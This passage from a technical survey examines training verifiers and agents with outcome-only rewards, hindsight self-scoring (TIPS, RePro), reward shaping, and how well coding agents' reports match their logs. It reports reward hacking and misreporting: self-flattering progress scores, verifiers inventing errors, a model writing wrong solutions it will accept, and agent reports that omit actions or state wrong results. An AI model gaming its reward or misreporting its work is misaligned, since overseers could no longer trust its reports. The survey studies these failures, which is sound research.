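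Progress advantage could also predict whether a finished run had succeeded. AUROC measures this as the chance that a successful run gets a higher score than a failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. On airline customer-service runs, AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 across the four models tested. On retail runs, it ranged from 0.66 to 0.72. Claude Sonnet 4.6, reading the retail runs as a judge, did much better for three of the four models, at 0.85 to 0.90.

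Part of the difficulty is that the theory needs the exact model from which reinforcement learning started, which developers seldom release. The experiments mostly used the base model, an earlier stage, instead. In a controlled test on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, using the score to choose one of 128 runs gave a successful run for all 64 puzzles when the true starting model was the reference. When the base model replaced it, the choice was only 4.1 points better than random.

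## A verifier that writes step labels and is rewarded only for the outcome

Replays and implicit rewards compute step scores from a final result, using counts of successes or ratios of probabilities. A language model can instead read a finished run, reason about it, and write a label for each step. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) train such a model without any step labels to learn from. Their method, TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision), rewards the model only for correctly predicting whether the run succeeded. Although training never checks the step labels, they improved a lot on mathematics problems and modestly on agent runs.

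### How the reward reaches the step labels

The model being trained is a verifier that reads a task and another model's attempt at it. It is prompted to reason first, then write 1 or 0 for each step, and finally write 1 or 0 for the outcome. A step gets 0 if it is wrong, unsupported, or dependent on an earlier wrong step.

In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to compute 0 raised to a very large power. The attempt cites the rule that a positive number raised to the power 0 equals 1, and answers 1. In its reasoning, a small untrained model identified that the attempt had confused the base with the exponent, so it gave that step a label of 0. Finding the bad step also let the model conclude that the answer was wrong, and TIPS relies on this connection between finding bad steps and judging the answer.

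During training, the verifier writes several responses to the same attempt. A response gets a reward of 1 if its outcome prediction is right and 0 otherwise. The update uses GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Step-label tokens get the same advantage as the rest of the response, so a correct prediction makes the labels in that response more likely.

Suppose the verifier writes four responses to the appointment run, in which the agent set 15 May and reported 14 May.

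| Verifier's reasoning | Step labels | Predicted outcome | Advantage, calendar grader | Advantage, email grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 15 May in the action log | 1, 0, 0, 0 | Failed | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Trusts the narration | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Succeeded | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Objects to opening the calendar | 0, 1, 1, 1 | Failed | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Trusts the narration | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Succeeded | −0.5 | +0.5 |

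With the calendar grader, the response that found the wrong date gets +0.5, but so does the response that objected to a good step. The method can still work because real checks predict outcomes better than made-up objections. If checking leads to the right prediction 80% of the time and guessing does 50% of the time, and each accounts for half the responses, the average reward is 0.65, so checking has an average advantage of +0.15 and guessing has −0.15.

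The email grader passes the run, which reverses every sign, so training favours the responses that accepted the agent's account over the one that found the mistake. TIPS needs no step labels, but it depends on accurate outcome labels as much as replays do.

### A bound on what the reasoning contains

Fan and colleagues support their method with a result from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. Let $D$ be the true outcome, $Y$ the true step labels, $Z$ the verifier's written reasoning, and $R$ the model's internal representation of the task and attempt before it writes anything. The bound is

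$$I(Z;Y\mid R) \;\ge\; H(D\mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid Y,R).$$

The left side is the information about step correctness that the reasoning adds to $R$. On the right, $H(D\mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome before any reasoning. $P_e$ is how often the verifier predicts the wrong outcome, and $H_b(P_e) = -P_e\log_2 P_e-(1-P_e)\log_2(1-P_e)$ converts that error rate into bits. $H(D\mid Y,R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if someone knew the correct label of every step.

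The proof first bounds what the reasoning reveals about the outcome. The prediction is computed from $R$ and $Z$ alone, so knowing both leaves no more uncertainty about the outcome than knowing the prediction does. By a standard result, Fano's inequality, that uncertainty is at most $H_b(P_e)$. Hence

$$I(Z;D\mid R) \ge H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e).$$

It then asks how much of this information concerns the steps. Expanding the information that $Z$ carries about $Y$ and $D$ together in two different orders gives

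$$I(Z;Y\mid R) \ge I(Z;D\mid R)-I(Z;D\mid Y,R).$$

The last term is the information about the outcome that the reasoning adds to the step labels. It is at most $H(D\mid Y,R)$, and combining the two inequalities gives the bound.

In an invented example, the outcome starts with 0.9 bits of uncertainty and the verifier is wrong 10% of the time, so $H_b(P_e)$ is 0.469. If the steps leave only 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 0.9 − 0.469 − 0.1 = 0.331 bits about step correctness. If the steps leave 0.5 bits, the bound is −0.069, which gives no constraint because information is never negative. Raising the error rate from 10% to 20% lowers the bound in the first case from 0.331 bits to 0.078.

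Even a large guarantee would not mean that the verifier can locate an error. Suppose its reasoning consists only of "This attempt failed" or "This attempt succeeded", and it is always right. This meets the bound exactly, because the outcome reveals something about whether the steps contain an error, but it doesn't reveal where the error is. The outcome has only two possible values, so the bound can never guarantee more than one bit, whereas identifying one of eight equally likely error positions takes three bits.

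The reasoning can also contain information about the steps even when the labels are wrong. A verifier that reversed every label would give complete information about the steps but get every label wrong. The bound covers the reasoning but not the labels written after it, and the reward doesn't depend on those labels. A verifier could detect the 15 May date, correctly predict failure, and still label step 2 good without losing any reward. Only experiments can show whether the written labels are right.

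### What ProcessBench measures

The main test of the labels is ProcessBench, the error-finding test on which replay-trained PRMs did poorly. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Only the first wrong step counts, because it is debatable whether a later step that does valid algebra on a wrong number is correct.

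Experts with doctoral-level mathematics training marked the errors. Three experts read each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The team discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed, so the test leaves out many of the cases that are hardest to judge.

F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a model that accepts everything scores 0. A model with accuracies of 60% and 90% scores 72. The headline figure is the average F1 over the four parts.

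The annotations also help estimate how closely steps and answers are connected. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% contained a wrong step in GSM8K, 18.8% in MATH and 51.8% in Omni-MATH. Each part has equal numbers of right and wrong final answers. Knowing only whether a solution contains an error therefore leaves about 0.11 bits of uncertainty about whether its answer is correct in GSM8K, 0.37 in MATH and 0.70 in Omni-MATH. Knowing the full labels and the text would reduce this uncertainty, so these figures are upper estimates of $H(D\mid Y,R)$. Still, the Omni-MATH figure is high enough that the bound may guarantee nothing there.

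The reward can even discourage the verifier from finding errors in such solutions. When the answer is right, a verifier that spots a wrong step and concludes that the answer is wrong gets no reward, while one that misses the error gets full reward.

### Results in mathematics

Fan and colleagues trained verifiers on 3,200 solutions to MATH training problems, each labelled only for whether its final answer was right. Most of their comparisons use the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. The Thinking version writes longer reasoning before it answers.

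| Model | Training as a verifier | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | TIPS, 3,200 outcome labels | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | TIPS, 3,200 outcome labels | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Replay labels, cleaned up with SCAN | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Implicit rewards, 3,200 outcome labels | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Implicit rewards, 197,000 outcome labels | 41.5 |
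| o1-mini | None | 87.9 |

TIPS's score of 77.7 is the fairest one to compare with replays and implicit rewards, because those methods also started from the Instruct version. It is 16 points above replays and 36 above the better implicit model, which had about sixty times as many outcome labels. o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model that received only a prompt, still has the highest score in the table. On Omni-MATH, where the bound may guarantee nothing, TIPS still raised the Thinking version's score from 59.4 to 80.0.

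Some of the 25-point gain for the Thinking version may come from better-behaved output. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that untrained reasoning models asked to judge steps often looped, ran out of space, or solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution. Such responses contain no usable label, and training can fix that without improving the model's judgment. In a test of choosing among eight answers, the untrained Thinking version reached 72.8% accuracy, and TIPS raised this only to 73.3%. A majority vote reached 67.8%, and a perfect choice would have reached 78.1%. But this test depends heavily on predicting the outcome, so it is a weak measure of step labels.

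Better problem-solving does not seem to explain the gain. Fan and colleagues also trained the Instruct version to solve problems, rewarding correct final answers. It did slightly better than the TIPS model on two competition-level tests but scored 62.8 on ProcessBench, lower than before this training.

Training worked poorly without written reasoning. When the Instruct version was prompted to give labels and a prediction without reasoning, training raised F1 by only 0.7 points instead of 13.9, and outcome-prediction accuracy fell by 5.6 points. This model wrote almost the same response every time, which usually gives a group equal rewards and leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. The lack of variety may therefore explain the failure as much as the missing reasoning does.

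### Smaller gains on agent runs

For agents, Fan and colleagues trained the verifier on 2,905 runs and tested it on *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of runs labelled by humans. The benchmark covers HotpotQA questions, web research in GAIA, tool calls in BFCL, and simulated customer service in τ²-Bench. They measured first-error accuracy, the share of runs for which the verifier correctly locates the first wrong step.

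| Model, before → after TIPS | HotpotQA | GAIA | BFCL | τ²-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 57.2 → 58.0 | 35.6 → 38.0 | 34.8 → 35.6 | 42.4 → 48.4 | 42.5 → 45.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.4 → 61.2 | 33.6 → 41.2 | 37.2 → 43.6 | 43.6 → 50.4 | 43.7 → 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 56.8 → 53.6 | 31.6 → 48.8 | 30.8 → 32.4 | 46.8 → 49.2 | 41.5 → 46.0 |

Each part has 250 runs, so the 0.8-point gains amount to two runs and the 3.2-point loss on HotpotQA to eight. The averages are more reliable, and all three rose. Even so, the best verifier misplaces the first error in about half of the runs. The training runs came from the same four benchmarks, with near-duplicates of the test tasks removed, so the results do not show whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar tools.

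Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to a looser connection between steps and outcomes. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, even if no single step is clearly wrong. Agents can also succeed despite incorrect steps, as in HotpotQA, where human annotators marked 14.0% of the steps in successful runs as incorrect.

This explanation is plausible, but the results on individual benchmarks do not clearly support it. The annotators marked 64.3% of the steps in failed BFCL runs correct, compared with 25.5% in failed HotpotQA runs, yet the 4-billion-parameter Thinking version gained much more on BFCL. The share of correct steps is a poor measure of how closely the labels are connected to the outcome, though. If a run has nine good steps and one fatal one, the labels would be enough to predict the failure even though most of the steps are correct.

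In appointment runs, too, the outcome can be only loosely connected to the steps, because the calendar grader passes a run that sets the right date but emails the customer the wrong one. A verifier that predicts failure because of the email then gets no reward. Training on such runs would teach the verifier to overlook a harmful step, or at least to stop using it in its prediction.

### Right predictions with wrong labels

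Outcome predictions and step labels usually improved together during training, with correlations between 0.78 and 1.00. That is modest evidence of a link, because any two measures that rise over the same period will correlate. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model, quickly became better at predicting outcomes, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. A version of the model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 improved on both measures and then held steady.

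Fan and colleagues suspect that the older model learned to recognize solutions that were probably wrong without checking them step by step. It could have done this from surface signs such as a hesitant style or an unusual answer. They suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and responses start getting shorter, which requires no step labels. The rule helped in their experiments, but they derived it from those same experiments.

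*RL Tango* (2025) had already trained a step-labelling verifier with rewards only for outcomes and correct formatting. The model whose solutions it judged was still learning too, and its solutions were mostly wrong at first. The verifier soon learned a cruder shortcut, predicting "incorrect" every time, which usually earned the reward. Giving more weight to the rare correct solutions prevented this. Like TIPS, the method appeared to produce accurate step judgments once training was stable.

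A verifier can also locate an error correctly but explain it wrongly. Two annotators with PhD-level training checked the TIPS-trained Instruct version on 60 ProcessBench solutions. It located the first error correctly in 47 of them, but its explanation was accurate in only 38 of those 47. The location and explanation were therefore both right in 63% of the solutions, with a margin of error of about ±12 points. The other nine correct locations would still count as successes on ProcessBench, but their explanations would mislead an engineer who relied on them to fix the solutions.

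*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes the same weakness in a verifier of mathematical proofs. The verifier's reward depended on giving a proof the same score as human experts, so it could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing errors to justify it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* therefore adds another model that checks whether the claimed errors exist and whether they justify the score, and this model's judgment counts toward the verifier's reward. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) instead compares the verifier's claimed errors with expert annotations and uses the result as a reward. Either approach would fix this weakness in TIPS, but expert annotations bring back the cost that TIPS avoids, and a checking model can make mistakes.

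### Verifiers trained on explicit step labels

Other verifiers also reason before they label but learn from examples with known step labels. Khalifa and colleagues used the human labels in PRM800K to build one, ThinkPRM. They had a 32-billion-parameter model write checks of existing solutions and kept a check only if all its step labels matched the human labels. A thousand such checks, covering about 8,000 step labels, were enough to fine-tune ThinkPRM.

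In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used replays instead of people to label steps. A step counts as good if the success rate after it is at least 80% of the rate before it. In the earlier replay example, the success count under the calendar grader fell from 6 out of 8 to 2 out of 8 when the agent set the wrong date. That is a third of the previous rate, so the step would count as bad, although it would count as good under any-success labelling. A 32-billion-parameter model then wrote an analysis of each step and a short program to check it, which the software ran. Zhao and colleagues discarded every solution in which this model's labels disagreed with the replay labels, which removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples.

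Their 7-billion-parameter verifier scored 75.2 on ProcessBench, and the 32-billion-parameter one scored 77.6. Voting over eight responses raised the scores to 80.5 and 82.6. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data to answer yes or no without reasoning scored 60.0, so most of the improvement came from the written analysis, as it did in TIPS. A version trained without programs reached 78.8 with voting. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM scored 59.1. These verifiers started from older models than TIPS did, so their lower scores do not show that training on outcome rewards works better than training on step labels.

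One ThinkPRM experiment suggests the opposite. Khalifa and colleagues kept every check whose label for the last step agreed with whether the final answer was right, whatever the other labels were. This gave them 128,000 checks instead of 65,000, but the resulting verifier was substantially worse at guiding a search for solutions.

The training methods may explain why outcome labels failed in the ThinkPRM experiment and worked in TIPS. A model fine-tuned on filtered checks learns to copy every wrong label that passes the filter and learns nothing from the rejected checks. GRPO also lowers the probability of responses with wrong predictions, and it keeps drawing new responses as the verifier improves. Model size may also explain the difference, because the ThinkPRM experiment used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, and TIPS was less stable with a weaker model. A direct test would train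 the same model with GRPO on the same solutions, once rewarding correct outcomes and once rewarding correct step labels. Fan and colleagues' matched comparisons do not include this test.

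## An agent that scores its own progress after the run

TIPS trains a verifier on runs that another model produced. An agent can also label its own runs, which removes the need for a second model but lets the agent influence its own reward. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces RePro, a method that trains agents this way. At each step, the agent estimates how much of the task is complete, then chooses an action. After the run, it learns the result and scores every step again. Its reward includes both the changes in these later scores and the result from the environment.

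### Asking for estimates without training

Ma and colleagues first tested whether progress estimates help an agent act. On WebShop, they had a DeepSeek model and GPT-5.1 each assess its own progress at every turn, then passed the assessment to a second call that chose the action. In one version, the model first read example runs from a separate training set, which the same model had scored knowing how each run ended.

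| Assessment passed to the agent | DeepSeek, success | GPT-5.1, success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 42.8% |
| Its own, without examples | 53.5% | 36.3% |
| Its own, after examples scored in hindsight | 59.6% | 47.3% |
| Its own, after the same examples with made-up scores and reasons | 57.8% | 45.3% |

Direct self-assessment made both models worse. In one case, the model estimated 80% progress because it counted a color as selected when the color was only available. With hindsight examples, it described the color as available and estimated 45%.

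The last row of the table shows that the hindsight scores account for only part of the improvement. Examples with hindsight scores raised success by 3.35 points on average, and the same examples with made-up scores raised it by 1.45, so the real scores added about two points. The pattern did not hold for Qwen2.5-3B, one of three smaller models. Hindsight examples lowered its success from 12.5% to 10.6%, while made-up scores raised it to 16.0%.

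### Learning to rescore from another model's examples

Small models do not reliably produce usable reflections when asked, so RePro starts with a warm-up. Ma and colleagues collect successful runs from agents they have already trained, and DeepSeek-V4 scores every step in hindsight. They replace the estimates in each run with these scores and add DeepSeek-V4's full reflection as a final turn. The agent then learns to imitate the edited runs, including the actions, estimates and reflection.

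The warm-up contains only successful runs, so the agent sees many examples of progress rising to 100% and no failed runs with honest scores. During reinforcement learning, it has to score failures too. The rescoring prompt also encourages rising scores, because it calls for a first score near 0, a last score near 100 if the run succeeded, and values that generally do not fall.

Ma and colleagues say the agent reviews its complete run, but the prompt they print includes only the actions, the estimates the agent wrote beside them, and the outcome. The prompt contains no text from the pages the agent visited, so an agent that misread a product page would have little to help it notice the mistake.

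### The reward terms

Let $\tilde p_t$ be the estimate the agent writes at step $t$ while acting, and $p_t$ the score it gives that step afterwards. Both lie between 0 and 1, and both describe progress before the agent takes action $a_t$. For a run of $T$ steps, RePro adds these terms to the environment's reward:

| Term | Formula | Weight used |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, for each step before the last | $\beta(p_{t+1}-p_t)$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
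| Agreement between estimate and later score, for each step | $\frac{\alpha}{T}\max(0,\,1-\lvert p_t-\tilde p_t\rvert)$ | $\alpha = 0.2$ |
| Correlation between the two series, once per run | $\alpha_{\text{corr}}$ times the Pearson correlation | $\alpha_{\text{corr}} = 0.3$ |
| Format of the reflection, once per run | +0.1 if valid, −0.1 if not | |
| Penalty for poor first and last estimates, once per run | $-w_p(\lvert\tilde p_1\rvert + \lvert\tilde p_T-1\rvert)$, with the second part only for successful runs | |

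The progress term rewards a step for how much the score rises after it. The next table shows the term's value for each step of the appointment run under two invented sets of hindsight scores, with $\beta$ set to 1 for readability.

| Step | Flattering score | Reward | Corrected score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (opens calendar) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 (sets 15 May) | 0.3 | **0.4** | 0.3 | **−0.1** |
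| 3 (emails "14 May") | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 (stops) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.9 | | 0.2 |

Correcting the flattering scores changes the wrong date from the most rewarded step in the run to the only step that loses reward.

Every score between the first and the last enters the total once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total depends only on the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\beta(p_{t+1}-p_t)=\beta(p_T-p_1).$$

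An agent therefore can't accumulate reward by repeatedly lowering and raising its score. Under the prompt's instructions, scores for successful runs start near 0 and end near 1, so each of these runs should earn about $\beta$ in total. Failed runs can earn between 0 and $\beta$, depending on how close to success the agent thinks it came.

With $\beta$ at its actual value of 0.1, the agent earns only 0.07 more for the flattering scores than for the corrected ones. The agreement terms make a bigger difference. If the agent also wrote 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 while acting, it earns the full 0.2 for agreement and 0.3 for correlation by repeating those numbers afterwards, but only 0.14 and about 0.15 by correcting them. Altogether, honest rescoring lowers the reward for this run by about 0.28. The agreement terms are meant to teach the agent to make better estimates while acting, but in this run they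 penalize it for finding its mistake afterwards.

The environment's reward is much larger. Ma and colleagues class a run as successful if its reward is at least 9 and as failed if it is below 1. In a group with both successes and failures, a difference of 0.28 hardly matters. But if every run in the group fails, the agent's own scores can determine which runs the update favours. For example, if a group has four failed runs, two with the flattering scores and two with the corrected ones, and the update divides by the standard deviation, as in standard GRPO, the runs with flattering scores get an advantage of +1 and those with corrected scores get −1.

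### Potential-based shaping and hindsight

The progress term closely resembles a classic way of giving an agent intermediate rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding a certain kind of reward leaves the best policies unchanged. A function $\Phi$, called the potential, gives every state a number, and each move from state $s$ to state $s'$ earns the extra reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

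where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the theorem together with its converse. If an extra reward for moves between states must preserve the best policies whatever the task's rewards and transitions, it has to take this form, apart from a change in the scale or offset of the original reward.

The proof relies on the same cancellation as above. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that shaping changes a run's discounted total by $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so $\Phi(s_0)$ shifts every policy's total equally. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ approaches zero as the run gets longer. But for runs that end, the potential must be zero in every terminal state, according to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward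 Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

RePro does not meet this condition. To meet it in the appointment run, the last step's progress reward would have to cancel the final score, making it −0.9 under the flattering scores and −0.2 under the corrected ones. The progress rewards would then total zero in both cases, and the agent would gain nothing from flattering scores over the whole run. RePro instead gives the last step a progress reward of 0, so the total stays at 0.9 or 0.2. This is useful because it lets the agent learn from a group in which every run failed, but it also means the agent can be better off failing with a high score than with a low one.

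Scoring in hindsight invalidates another part of the proof, because a potential gives a state the same number whatever happens next, while RePro's score for a state depends on the rest of the run. This matters because RePro builds on GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that compares whole runs and also compares actions that different runs took after the same observation. Suppose two failed runs reach the same calendar page and both end with a score of 0.5. In hindsight, the agent scores the page 0.4 in the first run and 0.1 in the second. Ignoring discounting, the progress from that page onwards is 0.1 in the first run and 0.4 in the second. The second run's action looks better only because the agent gave the page a lower score. With an ordinary potential, the page's score would be the same in both runs and would cancel out when their actions were compared.

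Later work has relaxed the theorem's conditions but still does not cover this case. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on the states visited so far. The estimates that the agent writes while acting come closer to meeting this condition, because they use only the past. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) restores the guarantee with a method called PIES, which reduces the extra reward to zero by the end of training. RePro could do the same by lowering $\beta$ and the other weights over time.

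A smaller mismatch is that RePro compares actions using returns with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.95 but leaves $\gamma$ out of the progress term. The discounted rewards therefore do not cancel exactly, and progress early in a run counts for slightly more than the same progress later.

### Whether training rewards self-flattery

RePro's reinforcement learning update covers only the tokens the agent wrote while acting, which include its reasoning, estimates and actions. The update does not directly train the agent to repeat the words of its later reflection, even if they are flattering. The reward for a correctly formatted reflection also goes to the text written during the run. In TIPS, by contrast, the update covers the verifier's step labels.

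This removes the agent's most direct incentive to overrate its progress, but an indirect one remains. The rescoring prompt contains the estimates the agent wrote while acting. If high estimates lead to more generous scores afterwards, runs with high estimates will receive more reward, and training will make such estimates more likely. The same weights also produce both the estimates and the later scores, so training on one can change the other. Removing the estimates from the rescoring prompt would stop them from directly influencing the scores and show whether that influence matters.

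Flattery can do harm even if training never increases it. In the appointment run, a flattering reflection rewards setting 15 May whether or not the agent learned to flatter itself during training. There is some reason to expect flattery, since *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that language models rate their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models. RePro tells the agent whether the run succeeded, which should limit the bias more for steps near the end of the run than for those in the middle.

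*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how training can exploit a lenient scorer. It trained models against a judge deliberately biased towards self-praise. The judge's scores kept rising, while scores without the bias fell or levelled off. The effect should be weaker in RePro, because self-assigned scores are a small part of its reward, whereas the biased judge supplied the main reward.

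### Results on three tasks

Ma and colleagues tested RePro on WebShop, ALFWorld and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, with 256 test tasks each. Their main baseline also uses reinforcement learning and prompts the agent for progress estimates, but it leaves out the hindsight scores. The figures below are average success rates over the later part of training.

| Task and model | GiGPO | Training with a progress prompt | RePro |
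|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 59.8% | 67.2% | 76.1% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 63.6% | 68.2% | 79.7% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8% | 74.7% | 80.5% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84.4% | 78.5% | 96.0% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | 90.1% | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 76.1% | 74.1% | 81.6% |

RePro improved on the progress prompt by 5.8 to 11.6 points on WebShop and beat both baselines on every task. Its advantage over other ways of using progress estimates was less consistent. For example, another variant in the paper reached 97.8% on ALFWorld with the 7-billion-parameter model, slightly above RePro.

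The warm-up gives RePro access to examples that the baselines lack, so these comparisons do not separate its effect from that of the hindsight scores. The WebShop ablations do separate the two effects. They compare the best result each version reached during training.

| Version | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RePro | 81.3% | 84.0% | 84.8% |
| Warm-up, then GiGPO without hindsight scores | 75.0% | 78.9% | 79.7% |
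| Warm-up only | 0% | 28.5% | 61.7% |
| RePro without warm-up | unstable | unstable | 80.1% |

With the same warm-up, the hindsight rewards added 5 to 6 points for each model, or 13 to 16 of the 256 tasks. A gain of that size in a single comparison would be weak evidence, but the gain was similar at all three model sizes. The warm-up alone did not produce a good agent, though the two smaller models needed it for stable training.

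The ablations do not show which reward term helps, because the second version drops the progress, agreement and correlation terms together. No version trains with made-up hindsight scores, which would be a useful test because such scores produced almost half of the improvement in the pilot. Some of the training gain could similarly come from the act of estimating progress, or from a reward that varies within groups where every run failed.

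### How accurate the scores are

WebShop, ALFWorld and Sokoban don't provide correct progress values to compare the scores with, and Ma and colleagues say they do not establish how accurate the pilot's estimates are. For the trained agents, they mainly measure quality by subtracting the average last score in failed runs from the average last score in successful ones. The difference was 6.4 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 31.6 for the 3-billion and 11.1 for the 7-billion, compared with less than 2 for the baseline.

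The agent already knew the result when it wrote these scores, and the prompt told it to end successful runs near 100. An agent that wrote 100 after every success and 0 after every failure would have a gap of 100 points without assessing any steps. The gap therefore shows that the scores reflect the outcome, but not whether they credit the right steps.

The gaps between final scores for successful and failed runs are surprisingly small. If the 7-billion-parameter model scored its successful runs near 100 at the end, its final scores for failed runs averaged about 89. Those scores could be inflated, but they could also be fair, because an agent that buys the right mouse in the wrong color has completed most of the task.

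Score changes within a run are slightly more encouraging. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores dropped by more than 10 points at some point in 20% of its failed runs but in almost none of its successful ones, even though the prompt discouraged falling scores. The baseline's scores hardly changed. Still, an agent that knows it failed may add a drop without having found the step that caused the failure.

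Ma and colleagues also report that changes in the hindsight scores correlated positively with the step-level advantages in 91.5% of training runs. They take this as a sign that the scores assign credit meaningfully. But the rewards used to calculate the advantages include those same changes, so some correlation is expected anyway.

In one of their examples, an agent looking for a dress shirt mistook a Henley T-shirt for one. Its progress estimates went from 0 to 100, then to 0, 50 and 100 as it chose options and bought the shirt. If these were its hindsight scores, the failed purchase would earn the same total from the progress term as a perfect run, because the agent judged its progress using the same misunderstanding that caused the failure.

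### Other agents that use hindsight scores

Other recent systems also turn a language model's evaluation of a finished run into rewards. They differ in how they combine the scores and in whether training changes the scorer. In *AgentEvolver* (2025), a language model reads the task, the run and the final score, and labels each step GOOD (+1) or BAD (−1). The system normalizes these values and then adds the final result at the last step.

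The final score changes what the labels mean. A step in a successful run is GOOD if it contributed to the solution, while a step in a failed run is GOOD only if it corrected or reduced an error. Opening the calendar is therefore BAD under the calendar grader, which fails the appointment run, but GOOD under the email grader, which passes it. AgentEvolver's rewards also do not cancel out as RePro's do. Later rewards count toward earlier steps, as in the step-level version of GRPO, so an agent could gain by adding steps that look useful.

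*RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the agent score the whole run once, based on how many of its subtasks it completed. The extra reward is the amount by which this score exceeds the best average success rate the agent has achieved so far on the task. If that rate is 50%, a failed run with a score of 0.75 earns 0.25. Once the rate reaches 80%, the same run earns nothing. This limits how much the agent can gain by overrating itself on tasks it has mastered, but on a task it has never solved, its whole score becomes reward.

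RetroAgent reached between 78.9% and 82.3% on WebShop with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 66.9% for GRPO. It also stores written lessons from past runs and shows them to the agent on similar tasks, so the agent's scores for its own progress account for only part of the gain.

In one version of RetroAgent, reinforcement learning also trains the reflection. The agent predicts whether the run succeeded, and a correct prediction earns a reward that raises the probability of the whole reflection, including the progress score. As in TIPS, nothing checks whether that score is right. The reward for a correct prediction is multiplied by the run's reward, so correctly predicting failure earns something only if failed runs have a positive reward. If they get zero, the agent can learn to predict success every time.

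*PAIR* (2026) computes step rewards from the agent's internal representations rather than from scores the agent writes. Training could still change those representations and so affect the rewards.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested what happens when a model trains for a long time on rewards from its own judgment. The model solved reasoning problems and then answered questions about its solutions, and those answers determined its reward. Accuracy improved at first, then fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would accept. Its reasoning also became formulaic and disconnected from the problems. Including known answers for 10% or even 1% of the problems prevented the collapse.

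## How well agents' reports match what they did

The experiments with RePro could not show whether agents judged their own progress correctly. Coding agents' accounts are easier to check against action logs because the agents write their plans and reports in plain language. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares plans, reports and action logs from 5,851 sessions in which developers used agents on their own projects. Claude Code was the agent in 83% of the sessions.

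### What a report leaves out

A language model split each agent's final message into separate claims. Matching rules and a second model then linked each claim to at most one logged action. Omission is the share of actions that no claim refers to:

$$\text{Omission} = 1 - \frac{m}{|L|},$$

where $|L|$ is the number of actions in the log and $m$ is the number with a matching claim. Across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, omission averaged 0.906, so a report mentioned about one action in eleven.

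Much of this omission arises because reports are far shorter than sessions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so "I ran the tests after each of the twelve edits" would count as a mention of one action. Four claims about 59 actions therefore give an omission of at least 0.93, however honest the agent is. Omission is a better measure of how few steps someone could label from the report than of how much an agent conceals.

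Recoverability measures how well a reader could reconstruct an agent's actions from its report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model read only the report and list the types of action the report implied, such as reading a file or running a command. They compared this list with the log using F1, the harmonic mean of the share of listed actions that were right and the share of logged actions that the list included. The average F1 was 0.202. Length limits this score too, since a list of four correct actions from a log of 59 scores only 0.13.

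Short reports were a weak warning sign, since omission was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or deleted the agent's code. A fuller report can also be false. The last message of the appointment run, "Done. The appointment is on 14 May and the customer knows", covers two of the agent's three commands, far more than average, but gives the wrong date.

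### Drift towards the plan

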